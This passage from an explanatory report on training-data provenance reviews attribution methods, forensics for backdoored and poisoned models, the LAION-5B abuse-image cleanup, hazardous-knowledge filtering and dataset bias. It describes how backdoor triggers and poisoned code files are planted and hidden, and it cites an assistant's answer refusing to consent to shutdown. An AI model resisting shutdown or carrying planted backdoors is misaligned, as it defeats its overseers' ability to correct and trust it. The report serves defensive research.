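That protection disappears when a copy no longer carries the artist's refusal. If a fan reposts a poisoned picture on a site that strips metadata and allows crawlers, a careful developer may collect it in good faith. A public registry of poisoned works would help that developer, but a company that ignores refusals could also use it to remove the poisoned pictures and train on the artist's other work. Artists therefore have a reason not to say which images they have altered. A registry that listed only refusals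 would avoid this problem, because the developer could skip every listed work without knowing which ones were poisoned.

The conflict is worse for safety tools. An artist's refusal under the IETF's draft doesn't cover classifiers, so a team building one to detect violent images might still use the artist's pictures. If the artist had altered them, the classifier might learn from corrupted examples. The team would do better to ask for permission and an unaltered copy, or to leave the pictures out.

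## Can a model's bad behaviour be traced back to its training data?

Source rules and hashes will miss some poisoned data, so a developer may first learn of it when a model misbehaves. Training data attribution is the attempt to find the documents responsible. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues call this "a fundamental open problem" in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026). The available methods search the corpus for wording from the model's output, estimate each document's effect on the weights, compare the model's internal state across examples, or train the model to cite its sources.

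### Searching for the same words

Ai2's OLMoTrace highlights the parts of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. The program finds every stretch of the answer that occurs in the corpus and isn't part of a longer match. A match can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the matches made of the rarest tokens. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in their tests, keeps 23.
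3. For each match, it fetches up to ten documents.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

Searching 3.2 billion documents takes only about 4.5 seconds because Ai2 sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. The program can then look up a phrase the way a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. For most pretraining documents, the user can open the text and see the web address it came from, but only because Ai2 kept the addresses.

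Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match in the training data as the cause of a model's output. The model may have learned a fact from a paraphrase that the search can't find. If a phrase occurs in thousands of documents, the user sees only ten of them, chosen at random.

Small changes to the text can also defeat the search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, a change an attacker could easily make. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source first.

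### Estimating a document's effect

Influence functions are meant to measure causes. They estimate how an output would change if the corpus contained one more copy of a certain document, without anyone having to retrain the model. The idea comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to modern machine learning. The effect of training document z on the model's loss for a query q, such as a harmful answer to a particular prompt, is

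```
I(z, q) = − ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)
```

- L(q) is the loss on the query, which is low when the model finds that answer likely.
- ∇L(q) is the query's gradient. It has one number for each of the model's weights, showing how fast the loss on the query rises as that weight increases. The ᵀ means that the numbers are written as a row, so that they can be multiplied by the rest.
- ∇L(z) is the same thing for the training document.
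- H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus curves as the weights change. A large entry means that the rest of the corpus holds a weight firmly in place. The inverse, H⁻¹, therefore gives more importance to weights that are free to move.
- The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient. A negative result means that more of z would lower the query's loss and make the harmful answer more likely.

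The result is a rate. One extra copy of z in a corpus of N documents changes the query's loss by about I/N.

Take an invented model with two weights and a corpus of 100 documents:

```
∇L(q) = (2, 1)        H = | 4   0   |
                          | 0   0.5 |

document A:  ∇L(A) = (3, 0)    I = −(2 × 3 / 4)   = −1.5
document B:  ∇L(B) = (0, 2)    I = −(1 × 2 / 0.5) = −4
```

Another copy of document A would lower the query's loss by 0.015, and another copy of document B would lower it by 0.04, so B has more influence. An investigator who left out the Hessian would compare only the products of the gradients, which are 6 for A and 2 for B, and would wrongly suspect A.

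A real Hessian is far too big to compute. For a model with 52 billion weights it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, reached that size with several approximations:

- They replaced the Hessian with a similar matrix that never has negative curvature, and added a small constant, called damping, so that no weight counts as completely free. Their rule sets the constant at a tenth of the average curvature. In the example, that is 0.225, and the influences become −1.42 and −2.76.
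- They treated each layer of the model separately and described its part of the matrix with two much smaller ones. They covered only one of the main types of layer.
- They multiplied the query's gradient by the inverse matrix once and reused the result for every document.
- They didn't compute gradients for the whole corpus. They either picked out documents that shared unusual words with the query or scanned a sample of at least 10 million passages, handling dozens of queries in one pass.

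One of their queries was an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". A search for matching words would not have found the top two passages for the 52-billion-parameter model. The first came from a novel in which a lonely computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert.

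It is less clear that these passages caused the answer. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions are poor at predicting the results of retraining. The functions are better at estimating how the finished model would change if someone nudged it towards a document while keeping its weights and other outputs nearly the same. The researchers checked their approximations against this narrower standard. Their influence estimates also fell almost to zero when a training passage had the key phrases in the opposite order from the query.

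Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this partly to errors in approximating the Hessian and partly to fine-tuning that may stop before the weights settle. Their most basic objection is that a change in a model's weights needn't change its behaviour.

### Comparing the model's internal state

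The same team then developed a method that avoids the weights. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a representation, for every token. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, compare these representations in four steps:

1. Using a small set of examples, choose the layer whose representations differ most from those of the layer before. If none stands out, use the last layer.
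2. For the bad output and for every training example, save the representation of the prompt's last token, which should sum up the request.
3. Save the gradient for the response's first token. This shows how the representation would have to change for the model to begin that response.
4. Join the two lists into a signature, and score each training example by how closely its signature points in the same direction as the bad output's.

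```
signature(z) = [representation of last prompt token, gradient at first response token]
score        = cosine(signature(training example), signature(bad output))
```

Li and colleagues tested this on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on about 5,000 examples, including 250 planted ones that were either harmful or backdoored answers. For each method, the table shows what share of the 250 examples it ranked as most suspect were planted. Choosing at random would give 5%.

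| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoored examples |
|---|---|---|
| Representation gradients | 97–99% | Over 99% |
| LESS, an improved gradient method | 24–29% | 5–8% |
| Standard influence functions | 10–23% | 4–6% |

On one seven-billion-parameter model, the new method took 22 minutes, compared with 20 hours for standard influence functions. The method can also identify individual words. When Li and colleagues taught a model that the symbol for silver is Na, the method picked out "Na" in the training examples responsible.

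These are excellent results on fairly easy tests. Every backdoored training prompt began with the trigger "TY", and so did the prompts that later set off the backdoor. An investigator with one of those later prompts could probably have found the poisoned examples with an ordinary text search. The harmful examples were also unlike the everyday instructions around them. A real post-training dataset usually includes harmful requests that the model should refuse, and these would be much easier to confuse with the planted examples.

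### Training a model to name its sources

*DebugLM* starts earlier, during training. The developer gives each dataset a tag, which is a new token in the model's vocabulary, and trains on two versions of every example. For a prompt x and response y from dataset s, the two objectives are

```
standard = loss(y, given x)
debug    = loss(y followed by tag s, given debug marker and x)
total    = standard + β × debug
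```

Here β is the weight on the debug objective. Ordinary users never see the tags. A developer who puts the debug marker in front of a prompt gets the answer followed by the name of a dataset.

The researchers trained two eight-billion-parameter models on five datasets in two stages. On new questions, the models named the right dataset 95.9% and 95.7% of the time. A separate one-billion-parameter classifier that sorted the finished answers by dataset was right 98.0% and 98.6% of the time. A developer who only wants to sort answers by dataset can therefore do slightly better with a small extra model, without changing the main one.

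DebugLM did better than outside methods on multiple-choice questions, because the single-letter answers gave those methods almost nothing to match. It also beat the classifier on questions that combined facts from two sources, by 99.6% to 95.8% on one model. That second test was lenient, because each method got ten attempts and succeeded if both correct tags appeared at least once.

A correct tag also doesn't prove that the model learned its answer from that dataset. One of the five datasets consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. Qwen-3-8B, one of the two models, answered 77.1% of them correctly before the tagged training and 78.2% afterwards, yet DebugLM traced the answers to that dataset every time. Most of the knowledge must have come from the original pretraining, which had no tags. The model had learned to recognise what kind of question belongs to each dataset.

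Developers can use the tags to limit the damage while they investigate. If they add a dataset's tag after the debug marker, the model refuses almost every question related to that dataset and almost no others. But they can't add the system to a finished model without more training, and nobody has shown that it works with millions of sources. The researchers also warn that someone could fine-tune a model to give false tags.

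### Attribution against simpler tools

The most useful independent check is a benchmark, *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025). In one test, the researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and asked each method to rank the unsafe ones first. They then made the test harder by adding safe refusals of harmful requests. The table gives results for attribution on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with two safety classifiers for comparison. A score of 1 is perfect.

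| Method | Ordinary conversations only | Safe refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Similarity of representations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Similarity of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |

The classifiers rarely flagged the refusals, but the other methods often flagged them as unsafe because they were similar in style to unsafe examples. A developer who deleted everything these other methods flagged would also delete some of the data that makes a model safer.

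The benchmark didn't include Li and colleagues' representation gradients. Half of their signature is a representation of the prompt, which is much the same whether the response is harmful or a refusal. The other half depends on how the response begins, and refusals usually begin differently, so the method might distinguish harmful responses from refusals better than plain similarity does. Somebody should test this before relying on it.

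Safety classifiers find only the kinds of harm they were built to detect. There is no ready-made classifier for a false belief about silver or a backdoor nobody has seen before. Jiao and colleagues tested something closer to these cases by swapping names in the training documents, for example Google for Microsoft, so that shared words no longer gave away the source of a fact. For the eight-billion-parameter model, a keyword search found 31% of the relevant documents in its top 50 results. Comparing gradients found 63%, but so did comparing representations, which is simpler.

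*DataDignity* (2026) similarly adds documents on the right topic with the crucial facts removed, so that a method can't succeed by matching topics alone. Tests like these matter because a tool that only finds similar documents can look very much like one that finds the documents that caused a behaviour.

Different methods can also give different answers about the same output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the data. An investigator should therefore choose a method in advance, then check its answer by retraining the model without the suspect documents. When Jiao and colleagues retrained models without the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe, the models behaved more safely.

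### Forensics after an attack

Poison forensics traces a successful poisoning attack back to the training examples that caused it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Poison Forensics* as a complement to defences, which attackers keep finding ways around. The method sorts training examples into clusters, discards the clusters that appear clean, and repeats this until only the likely poison is left. Shan and colleagues reported that, in their tests, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poison.

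It does much worse on modern coding models. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, fine-tuned a model on 80,000 clean code files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones that taught it to write insecure code. Shan and colleagues' method missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files. Gao and colleagues' own system, CodeTracer, missed at most 3%. It starts from a user's report of a bad completion and works in three stages:

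1. A language model writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour, leaving out details such as variable names. Gao and colleagues call this a fingerprint.
2. A second program compares the unsafe snippet with every function in the training files and keeps the 500 files with the closest match.
3. The language model reads each of the 500 files and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

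A search costs about 33 cents and takes 47 seconds. CodeTracer still worked when the researchers increased the number of clean files to eight million and when the attacker padded the poisoned functions with irrelevant code to hide them.

Under one attack, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, or 0.05%. Even at that low rate, about two thirds of the files it flagged were clean, because there were only 20 poisoned files to find. A developer who only wants to delete the flagged files can tolerate these errors, but they matter a great deal if someone intends to accuse whoever wrote the files.

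CodeTracer does not examine the trained model. It finds files that contain the same flaw, so it can also flag insecure code that programmers wrote by mistake. Gao and colleagues provide better evidence of cause. When they removed the flagged files and trained again, the attack worked at most 3% of the time. This shows that the flagged set contained the poison, but not that every file in it contributed to the attack.

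CodeTracer also depends on honest user reports. An attacker could submit a made-up completion that resembles a competitor's code, and CodeTracer would flag the competitor's files. Gao and colleagues suggest having a person review the reports. The developer could also run the reported prompt several times to see whether the model ever produces the bad code.

Some forensic methods try to identify the contributor directly. In federated learning, many devices or organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) traces a poisoning attack to the participants responsible. This is possible because each contribution comes from a known participant. Files collected from the web can't be linked to a contributor in this way unless somebody recorded where they came from.

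### One investigation, with and without records

Suppose a company fine-tunes a coding assistant on 80,000 files from public repositories. A customer reports that the assistant has inserted code that would let an outsider take over a website. The company runs a tool like CodeTracer, which flags 60 of the files. The company has recorded each file's repository, the account that uploaded it, the date it was collected and its hash.

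The records show that 40 of the files come from 37 repositories, most of them years old and with many contributors, so these files look like ordinary bad code. The other 20 look like an attack, because they come from three repositories whose accounts were all opened in the same week.

*Finding sibling documents.* The company looks up everything else it took from the three repositories and finds 45 more files. Six contain a different flaw with a different trigger. Nobody had reported it, so the tool had no fingerprint to search for.

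To check the cause, the company retrains the assistant without the 65 files from these repositories. The assistant stops producing the bad code, even though the 40 older files are still in the corpus.

*Warning others.* The lineage shows that the company got the files from a public dataset, which it also used to train two other models. The company tests both models for the two triggers and sends the names of the repositories to the dataset's curator. Other developers can then search their own bills of materials for the dataset.

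If an earlier curator had kept only the text of each file and the label "GitHub", the tool would still flag the same 60 files, because it uses only their contents. The company could then delete all 60 and retrain, and the reported fault would go away.

But it couldn't look up the 45 sibling files, so the second backdoor would stay in the model. It could search the web for copies of the poisoned code, but the attacker might have deleted the repositories, and any remaining copies might belong to people who had reused the code innocently. It also couldn't tell which public dataset the files came from, or which of its other models had been trained on them.

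The company could still publish hashes of the poisoned files, but these would match only exact copies and would not cover the six files the company never found.

Records of whole datasets would not have been enough for this. Even with records of single files, the company could find only some of the other affected models, since few publishers name their training data. A more careful attacker would spread the 20 files across 20 old accounts, and then the records would show nothing unusual.

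Records without attribution would have helped even less here, because the company would have known where all 80,000 files came from but would have had no reason to suspect three repositories among thousands.

### When thousands of documents share the blame

The main objection to tracing behaviour is that most model behaviour doesn't come from a small set of documents. The best evidence for this comes from Grosse and colleagues, who measured influence on a scale where a score of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of an output by about 2.7. For the eight outputs they plotted, no passage scored that high, and few scored above 0.1, which corresponds to an increase in probability of about 11%. They conclude that the model learned these outputs from many passages together.

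Influence is uneven, however. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence on an output. But 1% of several million scanned passages is still tens of thousands, too many for anyone to read.

The objection is weaker for deliberate attacks, because the poisoned documents all have to train the model to do the same unusual thing. A few hundred documents were enough for the simplest backdoors, and a tool can look for what those documents have in common. But researchers needed half a million documents for more complicated backdoors, and each document might then have too little effect to stand out.

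Provenance can help in such cases by letting an investigator add up the effects of documents from the same source:

```
influence of a source = sum of the influences of its documents
```

Suppose a website supplied 20,000 pages, each with an influence of 0.00005. None of them would appear on a list of the most influential pages, but their combined influence would be 1, more than that of any single passage in Grosse and colleagues' examples. Calculating this total requires the pages' web addresses.

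The sum of the estimates for a site is only a rough guide to its effect on the model. Errors add up too, so if every estimate is slightly too high, a large site will appear responsible for the behaviour merely because of its size. The sum also ignores overlap, even though the ten-thousandth page that makes the same claim probably affects the model less than the first. Retraining without the site would show whether it was responsible, but few developers could afford to repeat pretraining.

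Another response is to explain a model's general tendency instead of a single answer. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) did this for a model's tendency to refuse requests. They built a simple formula that predicts refusals from 75 features of the model's internal state, then calculated how each of 200 fine-tuning examples would change the formula. Some examples mainly affected features they weren't meant to affect, and leaving those out improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points.

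This is a promising way to study a broad behaviour, but the formula approximates the model poorly. On a mix of harmful and harmless requests, its predictions of whether the model would refuse were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. An explanation of the formula may therefore leave out most of what the model does.

The objection is strongest for behaviour like refusing to be shut down. A complete provenance record could list the novel about Hal, the desert story and thousands of similar texts, but no single text would be responsible. No developer could sensibly delete every story in which a character wants to keep living.

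Attribution can still help explain such an answer. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that explanation is the one thing attribution offers that other tools for choosing data don't. Grosse and colleagues found that examples or descriptions of similar behaviour had the most influence on role-playing answers, which suggests that the model was imitating them rather than making sophisticated plans. They studied pretrained models smaller than the assistant that gave the answer, so the explanation may not hold for that assistant. If it does, the novels aren't at fault, so the developer's best remedy is probably to change the post-training.

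## Can provenance help locate and remove the sources of dangerous capabilities?

A curator who knows where an illegal image is on the web can delete the link to it. But no single text teaches a model to resist being shut down, and knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon is scattered across many scientific papers, most of which researchers wrote for good reasons. Skill at breaking into computers probably comes largely from ordinary code and manuals. If so, removing those sources would also make the model worse at programming.

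### The abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.8 billion image addresses and captions that the German non-profit LAION compiled from Common Crawl. Developers trained the Stable Diffusion image generators on parts of it. LAION had tried to filter out child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with its own software, but 404 Media reports that LAION's leaders knew the crawl might have collected some. Nobody had counted the abuse images, partly because the law forbids people to search for them.

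Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found a way to count them without viewing them. Thiel, the chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, described the work in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. It combined four methods:

1. Thiel sent the addresses of the most suspicious images to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetched each image and compared its fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so Stanford never held a copy.
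2. For each confirmed match, Thiel searched LAION-5B for images with similar content and sent their addresses to PhotoDNA too.
3. A classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn looked for abuse images that nobody had catalogued.
4. Thiel compared the exact hashes in the dataset's metadata with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view such images, checked the candidates. The search found 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse images. About 30% of the addresses Thiel checked were already dead, so earlier models may have learned from images that nobody can now examine. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the search found.

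LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023. LAION (2023) stressed in its notice that they contained only links and no images, but that distinction doesn't help anyone who trains a model on the images.

The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024. LAION (2024) explains that it already had hashes of the original images, having computed them in 2023 to keep out altered ones after Carlini and colleagues warned about poisoning. To find illegal images, it compared these with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with 3,114 from Thiel. The comparison identified 2,236 links to remove without anyone at LAION having to open them.

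LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links are probably dead. That limit is reasonable for exact copies of images the child protection groups had catalogued. But a resized copy has a different hash, and no list includes images that nobody has reported, so the count doesn't rule out Thiel's higher guess.

Thiel told Hendrix that the datasets were stored with a public history of every change, so deleting only the few thousand illegal links would have produced a list of exactly where to find abuse images. LAION therefore removed millions of other images at the same time. The less strict of its two new versions leaves out about 65 million entries, of which the 2,236 are roughly one in 29,000. Anyone with an old copy can delete the entries that are missing from the new version without learning which links were illegal.

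This procedure cleans datasets but not the models that developers have already trained on them. Thiel thought most of the harm came from the models, and estimated that thousands of them derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stanford wanted platforms to stop offering older versions, according to Fortune (2023). PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, which had worked on the model, later removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face. Lineage records could help platforms find the models derived from it, but most publishers on Hugging Face don't name a base model.

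Deleting the illegal images might not have removed the capability either. Thiel said the early models had also learned from lawful pictures of children and from adult pornography, and could combine the two. Thiel therefore recommended changing which kinds of material a dataset includes, as well as removing known links.

### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model stays ignorant of a subject if developers remove it before pretraining. They chose biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Their filter has two stages:

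1. A program searches each document for about 6,000 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and decides which ones to remove.

The strong version skips the classifier and removes everything the word search flags. The weak version uses the classifier only in the last part of pretraining, where it reduces the share of removed documents from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering increased the amount of computation by less than 1%.

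Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six kinds of classifier and chose a small language model trained on labelled examples. A larger model had scored slightly better on artificial test documents, but adding it as a second check made the filter useless on real documents.

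In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. Their most effective method replaces each medical token with a blank marker and keeps the rest of the document.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
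|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | Not stated | 1.8 billion |
| Data removed | 8.42% of documents in main pretraining | Not stated | 3% to 50% of tokens in a test of different thresholds |
| Score on the filtered subject | Near chance | Fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (chance is 25%) | Near chance on two medical exams |
| Other abilities | No loss found | No significant loss | Slight loss in biology |
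| Later fine-tuning | Resisted 10,000 steps | Not tested | Recovery took 13 times as much text as after unlearning |

Chen and colleagues describe their result as a 33% reduction, which measures the fall against the model's lead over guessing:

```
(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%
```

The model had little hazardous knowledge to lose, so this is modest evidence. O'Brien and colleagues' result is stronger, partly because they fixed a flaw in the test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology questions, so they also used a version that excludes questions other models could get right by seeing only the answer choices.

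Resistance to fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, and attackers can usually undo these within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the filtered knowledge either, though it quickly weakened another safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

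The attack took 17 hours on two processors, so the need for computing power won't stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get. The dataset they used, together with its companion datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

Rathi and Radford found a much smaller advantage for filtering whole documents. Recovering the lost knowledge took only 1.5 times as much text as it did after unlearning, a type of post-training that tries to erase knowledge. The two teams studied different subjects and models and compared filtering with different safeguards, so it isn't clear which figure would apply to a frontier model.

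### Did the filters use sources or content?

All three filters classified documents by their text. O'Brien and colleagues used source labels only afterwards, to see where the removed documents had come from. Most of those removed from the last part of pretraining came from Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, and from a general web collection. Removing them by source alone would have meant discarding a large part of the scientific literature.

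Source labels could still make a content filter more accurate. The filter appeared to be wrong about most of the documents it removed from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, including a question about protecting software from copying. It also removed a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that ended early because of Covid-19. A curator could apply the strict filter to biomedical papers and send documents from other sources to the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues note that developers can vary the number of stages in this way.

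Knowing where data came from is more useful for models trained on biological sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes how the developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. A curator can select such data by the name of the organism, without judging what each sequence could do. But users can fine-tune a model on the excluded data, and doing this with Evo 2 improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities.

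### Skills without a source

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists hacking as an unsolved case, because attackers and defenders need closely related skills. A developer could remove collections of working attacks, but a model that has learned how programs fail might still produce new ones. The review also leaves open whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

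Filtering also seems to work poorly on a model's general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that precise facts come from a small part of the corpus, whereas a model can be rude or obey a harmful request without any special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering appears to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

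### Controlling data by hazard

Developers could also restrict who gets hazardous data in the first place. Hausenloy and colleagues, whose proposals date from December 2024, suggest licences, background checks and limits on publication for the most dangerous datasets. Biosecurity data levels would organise such rules into grades, much as laboratories have biosafety levels. An invented scheme might look like this:

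| Level | Example | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Crop genomes | Anyone |
| 1 | Genomes of common human viruses | Registered users |
| 2 | Measurements of how mutations affect a virus | Vetted researchers with an approved project |
| 3 | The most dangerous experimental results | Analysis on a secure computer, with no downloads |

The level would have to stay with the data when somebody merged it with another dataset. A program could give the merged dataset the higher of the two levels, but, as with other warnings, a person would have to check the combination. Levels would be most useful for new data, because nobody can recall a genome that has been public for years.

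Simple forms of graded access already exist. Researchers must register to download the papers that O'Brien and colleagues used, and LAION asks users of Re-LAION-5B for their affiliation.

Hausenloy and colleagues also propose "know your customer" rules like those for banks. Companies that sell training data would verify the identity of anyone buying a large amount or a sensitive type, and record the sale. This would target the right problem if an attacker's main obstacle is getting good fine-tuning text, but it wouldn't affect people who collect free papers from the web or generate text with another model.

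Developers of the largest models would also have to report the size, sources, composition and filtering methods of their pretraining and post-training datasets to a government auditor. If somebody later found hazardous material in a dataset, the auditor would know which developers had used that dataset. Hausenloy and colleagues propose trialling canary strings first, then introducing these reports and customer checks, and making filtering compulsory only if necessary.

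Shared filters would spare each developer from building its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for shared filters that cover both weapons-related text and abuse images. Hash lists make it fairly easy to share filters for known images, but a shared filter for biology would require agreement on what separates hazardous knowledge from useful science.

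### Can the knowledge come back?

A model may be able to piece together a subject that was filtered out of its training data from the harmless documents that remain. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Removing tokens is partly a response to this problem, since it can delete a hazardous sentence from an otherwise ordinary article. Token filtering worked much better than removing whole documents. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

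The gap grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The tests also mostly measured recall of facts. A filter that works on a model of that size might fail on one that can work out a missing laboratory step from a textbook. Attribution might reveal some of the less obvious sources. In *Bergson* (2026), removing tokens chosen by attribution scores hurt a model's performance on biosecurity questions 21 times as much as removing random ones.

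Search tools are a more immediate problem. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the models were both fine-tuned and given passages. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the passage with a search tool could read it without the model's help. This is less reassuring if the person can't understand the passage but the model can explain it.

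The same weakness could be useful for models that stay on a company's own computers. The company could train a model without the hazardous knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and open the database only to trusted users such as vaccine researchers.

### Public lists and confidential records

A precise record of hazardous sources would save an attacker the work of finding them. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter removed, even though the subject was only a stand-in for more dangerous material. Their filter was so broad that the list would have included more than 30 million documents, many of them harmless. A more accurate filter would produce a shorter and more dangerous list.

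Publishing hashes instead of titles wouldn't conceal which scientific papers were listed, because anyone could hash every paper in a public archive and look for matches. LAION's method of hiding a few entries among millions of others works better, but it requires the curator to discard a lot of harmless data.

Safety teams can usually manage with confidential records, because few people need to know where a hazard is: the curator who removes it, the other developers who check their copies, and the auditor who confirms that they did. Confidential records are less useful to creators. A reporter can't ask for payment until she learns that a company used her article, and she can't learn that from a record only an auditor can read.

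Secrecy also harms safety by making it harder for outsiders to find harmful training data. Stanford could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published the images' addresses, and it found images that LAION's own filters had missed. Thiel suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees, and favours more openness about training data.

Developers could meet both needs by publishing the sources, makers and licences of their training data, and showing the hazard labels and the list of removed data only to an auditor. A reader might still notice that a virology journal was missing from the public record and guess why. Filtering out individual documents or tokens rather than whole sources reduces that risk, because the journal stays on the public list even after its most dangerous pages are removed.

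## Can provenance show where bias comes from?

A public list of sources would also help people who study bias, meaning a model's tendency to serve some groups worse than others or to describe them less fairly. A group may be missing from the corpus, so the model learns little about its language or circumstances. It may appear often, but mostly in stories about crime. Or the people who labelled the data may share assumptions that others would reject. Each of these problems calls for a different provenance field:

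| Possible bias | Field to check | What the field can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model works badly in some languages | Language | Dialects within a language |
| It knows little about some countries | Country | Whether local people wrote the text |
| It repeats outdated views | Date of writing | Old views in new text |
| It treats one group's experience as normal | Author group | How those authors describe other groups |
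| It links a group with crime | Source | Differences between pages on one site |
| It prefers answers its labellers liked | Annotators' backgrounds | Instructions the company gave them |

For most web pages a corpus has only an address and a crawl date, so researchers have to work out the rest.

### Who is missing

In the Data Provenance Initiative's audit of 3,916 datasets, Longpre and colleagues also counted 608 languages and found that the datasets came from organisations in 67 countries, but a few regions made nearly all of the data. The table gives each continent's share of text tokens and of hours of speech and video.

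| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 38.4% | 42.4% | 38.2% |
| Europe | 55.4% | 18.8% | 22.0% |
| Asia | 6.1% | 38.8% | 23.1% |
| Oceania | 0.1% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Africa | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| South America | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality between countries. It is 0 if all have equal shares and 1 if one country has everything. None of the three has improved significantly since 2013, although the number of countries represented has risen steadily. The number of languages has also risen without a significant improvement in equality, except that text now covers language families somewhat more evenly. Counting datasets can hide this inequality, since African organisations made 3.6% of the speech datasets but supplied only 0.1% of the hours.

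The country here is where an organisation has its headquarters, so if an American laboratory recorded Yoruba speakers in Nigeria, the recordings would count as North American. The text figures cover post-training datasets rather than web crawls, and the audit couldn't measure how often developers use each dataset.

### What filters remove

Web crawls already contain far more English than any other language, and filtering can narrow them further. Many developers use a quality filter, a program that scores how closely a page resembles text they consider good. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

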